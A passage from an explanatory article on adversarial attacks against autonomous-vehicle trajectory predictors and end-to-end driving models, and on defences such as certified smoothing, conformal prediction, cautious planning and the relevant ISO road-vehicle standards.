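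End-to-end models are a larger change, because they turn camera images directly into a driving plan. Lou and colleagues attacked VAD, a widely used model of this kind, in 100 asymmetric scenes. The mean average precision of its mapping fell from 50.8% to 19.4%. The average distance between its planned path and the reference path over the next three seconds rose from 0.77 m to 3.71 m, which is about the width of a lane, though this doesn't show how many of the plans would have led to a crash.

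None of the track defences would cover this attack, since it enters through the camera. MA2T, which adversarially trains end-to-end models module by module, is a closer fit for such a system. But it trains on bounded noise, whereas a flashlight completely wipes out part of an image, so the protection may not carry over.

Smoothing the camera images instead would run into a problem of scale. Suppose that glare changes a square of 100 by 100 pixels by half of the brightness range in all three colours. The L2 size of the change is

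$$0.5\times\sqrt{100\times100\times3}\approx 87,$$

on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues' best-known result for large photographs certifies 49% of them correctly at a radius of 0.5. A certificate for this kind of attack would have to describe it as a bright patch of limited area, not as a small change to every pixel.

### Planning around a certified region

A planner can treat a certified rectangle as an area to avoid. It checks where each candidate path would put the vehicle at every future time step, and rejects the path if the vehicle would come too close to the rectangle for that step. As long as the certificate holds, the chosen path also keeps clear of the smoothed prediction for the pedestrian's true track.

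A wider rectangle makes the vehicle brake more often. Suppose a pedestrian is walking along the pavement and her predicted path stays 1 m from the strip of road that the vehicle needs. With EqMotion's average FBD of 0.99 m, a square final rectangle centred on the path extends 0.7 m towards the road, so the vehicle can pass. Correcting the bounds for sampling error makes the rectangle at least 1.6 times as wide, so it extends at least 1.1 m and the vehicle has to slow down even though the pedestrian never leaves the pavement. With a radius of 0.75 m, the rectangle would extend more than 5 m, and pedestrians on either side could block an ordinary street.

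Needless braking is dangerous as well as annoying. One of the AdvDO attacks made the vehicle stop and caused a rear-end collision, though in a simulation where the following car could not react. A planner that stops for wide rectangles might cause the same kind of crash without an attacker.

A vehicle could use the same rectangles less cautiously, because the bounds are narrower for the first predicted steps than for the last, as Bahari and colleagues show. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s can stop in about 1.7 seconds if it brakes at 6 m/s². Allowing for some delay, it could therefore carry on as long as braking now would keep it clear of the rectangles for roughly the next two seconds, and check again a moment later with a new prediction. The wide rectangles at 4.8 seconds would then matter much less. This would probably prevent many needless stops, though the vehicle might sometimes have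 to brake hard.

Schumann and colleagues suggest giving the planner a simpler signal, how much the predictions vary across the noisy copies. They leave open whether this variation reliably measures the predictor's uncertainty. It could fail when the map is false, because the copies would then tend to agree. They also leave open whether existing guarantees for smoothed regression would give regions tight enough to be useful for trajectories.

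Neither RobustTraj's planner test nor Bahari and colleagues' robot simulation involved a planner that avoids certified regions.

In the AdvDO simulations, the outcome depended heavily on the planner. The optimising planner collided less often than the rule-based planner, but it left the road in 43 of 150 scenes when it followed a single plan and in 23 when it replanned. The rule-based planner never left the road because its design keeps it in the middle of the lane, but this also meant it couldn't dodge head-on collisions. A certified region might therefore help one planner and hardly change the behaviour of another, and a test that counts only collisions would miss part of the harm.

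### Covering the true future

A certified rectangle limits where the prediction can move, and the pedestrian may still walk somewhere else. Conformal prediction addresses the second problem. It uses a calibration set of recorded scenes that the model was not trained on:

1. Run the predictor on $n$ calibration scenes and record the distance between the predicted and true endpoint in each.
2. Sort the distances and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as $q$.
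3. Draw a circle of radius $q$ around each new prediction.

For $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 900th smallest distance. The circle contains the true endpoint with probability at least 90% if the new scene comes from the same distribution as the calibration scenes. This guarantee holds for any predictor, but a less accurate one produces a larger circle.

Bahari and colleagues point out that this guarantee, unlike a smoothing certificate, depends on the noise in the calibration data. An attacker breaks it by moving the prediction. If $q$ is 2 m and a false track shifts the predicted endpoint by 3 m, a pedestrian who goes exactly to the original predicted endpoint is outside the circle.

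The two methods can be combined. Calibrating the smoothed predictor on clean tracks gives a distance $q$ such that the pedestrian's real endpoint is within $q$ of the prediction for the true track at least 90% of the time. On the road, the vehicle computes the certified rectangle around the prediction for the observed track and extends it by $q$ in every direction. If the observed track is within the certified radius of the true one, the original rectangle contains the prediction that the true track would have given. The extended region therefore contains the real endpoint at least 90% of the time, whichever change within that radius the attacker makes.

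The resulting region is large. It would be about 5.4 m across with a $q$ of 2 m and EqMotion's average rectangle. It also protects only against false measurements. If an attacker actually drives a computed path, the observed track is the true one and the attacker chooses what the car does next, so calibration on ordinary traffic gives no guarantee about the car's future movement.

### What road-vehicle standards cover

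Separate standards also cover error and attack. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. A predictor that fails because a tracker's measurements are slightly noisy would be one example. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles more specifically, including unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI component. A robustness certificate could support a safety case under either document, since it also covers random errors within its radius. The scope statements set no perturbation size for trajectory predictors, so a manufacturer would have to justify the radius from measurements of its own detector and tracker. For a tracker with typical errors of 10 cm per coordinate, the radius would be about 0.4 m over nine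 positions, four times the one used in Bahari and colleagues' experiments.
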